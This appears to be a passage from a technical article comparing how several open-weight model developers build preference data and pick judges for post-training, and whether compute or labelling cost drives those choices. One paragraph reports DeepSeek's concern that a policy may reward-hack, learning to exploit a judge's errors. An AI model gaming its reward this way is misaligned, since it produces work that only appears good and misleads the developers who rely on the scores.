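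For Olmo 3 Instruct, the developers first tried to update the older pipeline by replacing GPT-4o with GPT-4.1 as the judge and using newer models to write the answers. The table shows average scores on nine benchmarks for a development version of the 7B model.

| Preference data | Average score |
|---|---|
| None | 51.9 |
| Data from the previous model, OLMo 2 | 55.5 |
| Updated pipeline, with GPT-4.1 and newer writers | 55.4 |
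| The same, with weak models always among the writers | 56.3 |
| The same, with the worst answer always rejected | 57.4 |
| Delta learning pairs only | 57.6 |
| Delta learning and GPT-judged pairs together | 60.4 |

Using a better judge and better writers did not improve overall results. Ettinger and colleagues suspect that nearly all the new writers were good, leaving too little contrast between the chosen and rejected answers. Making the rejected answers worse solved the problem. The averages include both gains and losses, however, as the updated pipeline raised the AlpacaEval win rate from 35.2% to 47.5% while scores for reasoning and precise instruction following fell.

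Delta learning alone did as well as the best GPT-judged data, so doing without the GPT judge did not obviously hurt performance here. Combining the two kinds of pair looks much better, but about two thirds of the gain comes from one benchmark, BigBenchHard, where the score rose from 49.5 to 66.9. On the other eight benchmarks, the combination beat delta learning alone by about one point on average.

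In both kinds of pair, the chosen answer tended to be longer than the rejected one, and in a fifth of them it was longer by more than 500 tokens. For chat prompts and longer conversations, Ettinger and colleagues therefore kept only pairs whose answers differed in length by at most 100 tokens. This lowered scores on mathematics benchmarks, but the developers preferred the more direct model in informal tests. The 7B model also did better after reinforcement learning, perhaps because shorter answers make better use of that stage's 8,000-token limit.

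### Large judges for small models

LLM-jp-4 consists of two models, one with 8.6 billion parameters and one that uses 3.8 billion of its 32 billion parameters for each token. Their judge, gpt-oss-120b, is an open-weight OpenAI model much larger than either, but it uses only about 5 billion parameters per token, so it takes less compute to run than its size suggests.

After supervised fine-tuning, each model wrote four responses per prompt, and the judge scored their helpfulness from 1 to 10. Liu and colleagues paired the best response with the worst, and kept the pair only if the best scored at least 7 and led by at least 2 points. Safety prompts had a separate five-point scale, on which the best response had to score at least 4 and lead by at least 1. To limit length bias, they also dropped pairs in which one response was more than 1.5 times as long as the other. These filters left about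 155,000 pairs for the smaller model and 144,000 for the larger one. Neither model wrote new responses during DPO, so this was offline training on self-generated pairs.

Licensing, rather than price, limits which judges Liu and colleagues can use. They build training data only with models whose open-source licences are compatible with their own release. They exclude GPT, Claude and Llama models because the terms conflict, or might conflict, with that policy.

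The restriction left gpt-oss-120b with a lot of influence. The model also generated most of the answers that LLM-jp-4 was trained to imitate during supervised fine-tuning, and filtered them for quality. Any stylistic bias or repeated mistake in its output could therefore enter at both stages.

NVIDIA uses an even larger judge for Nemotron-Cascade 2. The judge is a reasoning model that NVIDIA trained further with the approach behind HelpSteer3, a human preference dataset. It compares every pair of responses to a prompt, and the scoring gives a bonus to responses that are both good and concise. As in standard RLHF, human judgement influences the scores through the judge's training.

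### Fresh responses during training

Mistral uses online DPO for Ministral 3. The current policy writes two responses to each prompt, and a reward model estimates the probability $p$ that the first is better. Instead of declaring a winner, Mistral weights both possible labels by their probabilities. Leaving out a further rescaling, the loss amounts to

$$-\,p\,\log\sigma(\beta\rho)\;-\;(1-p)\,\log\sigma(-\beta\rho)$$

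where $\rho$ is the gap between the log-ratios of the first and second responses. The loss is lowest when $\sigma(\beta\rho) = p$. If the judge is 70% sure and β is 0.1, training stops widening the gap at about 8.5. With a hard label it would keep going, so an uncertain judge does less damage here, provided that its probabilities are accurate. Mistral adjusts them for this reason.

A response that gets stuck in an endless loop automatically loses, regardless of the judge's verdict. Mistral found online training particularly important for preventing such loops. *Ministral 3* reports that online training matched human preferences significantly better than offline training, but gives no figures for that comparison. It also doesn't disclose the judge's size or who labelled the judge's training data.

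Mistral trains the reasoning versions of Ministral 3 with GRPO, first on mathematics, code and visual problems and then on general requests. For the general requests, a language model checks each response against a list of criteria, and the reward is the share of criteria met. Mistral finishes with online DPO because reasoning models tend to be worse at conversation. This clearly improved the 8B and 14B models on chat benchmarks. The 3B model did not improve significantly on those benchmarks, but people in Mistral's internal tests preferred the version trained with online DPO.

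To save compute, Mistral made the models by repeatedly shrinking and retraining a 24B model, which takes far less pretraining than starting from scratch. It still chose online preference data, which requires generating responses throughout training, although generation takes fairly little compute for models of this size.

DeepSeek-V4 also trains on fresh responses. DeepSeek first uses GRPO to train more than ten specialist models in subjects such as mathematics and coding. Programs and test cases provide the reward for tasks with checkable answers. For other tasks, the policy itself judges responses against written criteria, and DeepSeek uses reinforcement learning to train it in both judging and writing.

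In earlier experiments, policies judged their own responses poorly, but they had not been trained to judge. DeepSeek describes its policy's scores as highly robust but gives no comparison with a separate reward model to support this. A network that both writes and judges responses might also overlook the same mistakes in both roles.

To merge the specialists, DeepSeek has the final model write responses and trains it to match the relevant specialist's probabilities at every token. Comparing only the probability of the token the model wrote takes less compute, but DeepSeek rejected this method because the estimates were noisy and often made training unstable. It instead compares probabilities across the whole vocabulary of more than 100,000 tokens.

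### Three motives that look alike

Developers may end up with no people in the training loop because they want to save compute, avoid human labelling or use checkable rewards. What they do with a larger budget shows which of these matters to them. For example, running a 235-billion-parameter judge on every pair of responses doesn't save compute, but it makes sense for a developer who wants good judgements without waiting for annotators.

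The clearest statement about human labelling is in *DeepSeek-V4*. DeepSeek stopped using conventional reward models for tasks that are hard to check, and notes that these models require extensive human annotation. It says its own method needs only a minimal set of human labels, but doesn't say how many. It doesn't mention compute as a reason for the change.

DeepSeek gives a different reason for preferring rewards that a program can check. *Modeling Authentic Research Trajectories* (2026) quotes the January 2025 report on DeepSeek-R1, an early open reasoning model. DeepSeek avoided neural reward models for R1-Zero, the version trained by reinforcement learning alone, because they "may suffer from reward hacking", meaning that the policy learns to exploit the judge's errors. It also abandoned judges that score each step of a solution, because steps were hard to define and check, and a model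 that scored them would be prone to reward hacking and need retraining. Retraining is partly a matter of cost, so cost was also a factor in that decision.

NVIDIA's recipes also suggest that developers use checkable rewards mainly for reasons other than a limited budget. *Nemotron 3 Super* (2026) describes reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards as the primary stage. Software engineering gets a separate stage because its tasks take much longer to run, and RLHF comes last, to improve instruction following and general conversation quality. *Nemotron 3 Nano* (2025) follows a similar order, and NVIDIA significantly increased post-training compute for that model while also making greater use of checkable rewards.

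### Where compute was the stated limit

Ettinger and colleagues extended the 32B Think model's reinforcement learning from 750 steps to 2,300. They report stopping because compute was limited, although performance was still improving. The extra steps raised the model's score on IFBench, a test of following precise instructions, from 47.6 to 68.1, so stopping early can reduce quality.

Compute also limited their experiments. Trials with long reasoning use a lot of compute, so they compared prompt mixtures using short answers without reasoning, then used the best three for the Think model. For the 32B model's reinforcement learning, they started from problems they had already filtered for the 7B model. Limited compute led these developers to use proxies for full-scale experiments rather than for human judgement.

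The judge probably used a small part of their compute. In the reinforcement learning stage for Think, programs could check responses to about four fifths of the prompts. Qwen3 32B judged the rest, writing at most 2,048 tokens each time, while the policy's responses averaged more than 10,000 tokens. The judge therefore wrote at most about 4% as much text as the policy, though it also had to read the responses. Generating responses took most of the compute, with 20 machines generating them for the 32B model and 8 training it.

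Commercial labels would have added little to the budget either. Ettinger and colleagues estimate that training Olmo 3 32B, up to the first Think release, cost $2.75 million, based on 56 days on 1,024 GPUs at $2 per GPU-hour. At the price Ai2 paid for Tülu 3, labels for all 260,000 preference prompts in Olmo 3 Instruct would cost about $10,000, or 0.4% of the training cost. The proportion would be much higher for someone who only fine-tunes an existing model, so the popular claim may be truer of small academic projects than of teams that train models from scratch.

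Ettinger and colleagues mention compute limits several times but never as the reason for their choice of judge, which is some evidence that compute didn't determine that choice. The same omission by a company is weaker evidence, because companies usually use technical reports to explain why a method works well and have little reason to add that limited compute ruled out a better one.

### Small and large teams

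The smaller teams in this group do not have the weakest judges, which suggests that tight budgets don't lead to weak ones. LLM-jp-4's judge is far larger than the models it helped train, and Ai2 used GPT-4.1 alongside its free labels. Resources seem to affect how much text the policy generates during training more than the strength of the judge. LLM-jp-4's training ends with offline DPO, while DeepSeek's systems can run hundreds of thousands of simulated computers at once for training and testing agents.

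The developers of Jais 2, a family of models centred on Arabic, started from public preference collections and rewrote the prompts (*Jais 2*, 2026). They report that DPO improved instruction following in both English and Arabic.

No two of these teams differ only in budget, so comparing their recipes can't establish how a given team would change its own with ten times the money. Mistral trains small models for devices with limited memory, not because it is a small organisation, and Liu and colleagues don't give cost as their reason for leaving out reinforcement learning. The recipes do show that a modest project can use a strong judge.

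### Private recipes and embedding judges

All the developers in the table publish their models' weights, and their recipes may be a poor guide to how Anthropic, OpenAI and Google train their leading systems. Liu and colleagues point out that the full development process of many state-of-the-art models isn't public. Research papers from those three companies supply only some of the missing information. Anthropic's work on Constitutional AI shows that in 2022 the company could train on comparisons labelled by a model, but not which judges it uses for Claude today.

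The judges in the table are all programs or language models that read the responses themselves, and none is a small network that runs on stored embeddings. The evidence for embedding judges, such as LENS and SparseRM, comes from research experiments, and it is not yet known how they would perform in training a widely used model.

A similar idea appears earlier in LLM-jp-4's development, in the selection of web pages for pretraining. Qwen3 32B rated the educational value of 450,000 pages, and Liu and colleagues used the ratings to fine-tune a small embedding model as a classifier. The classifier then scored all 24.5 billion pages in the collection in a day and a half on 128 GPUs. Scoring that many pages with a large judge would take an enormous amount of compute. Preference training involves only a few hundred thousand prompts, so a small judge would save developers much less.
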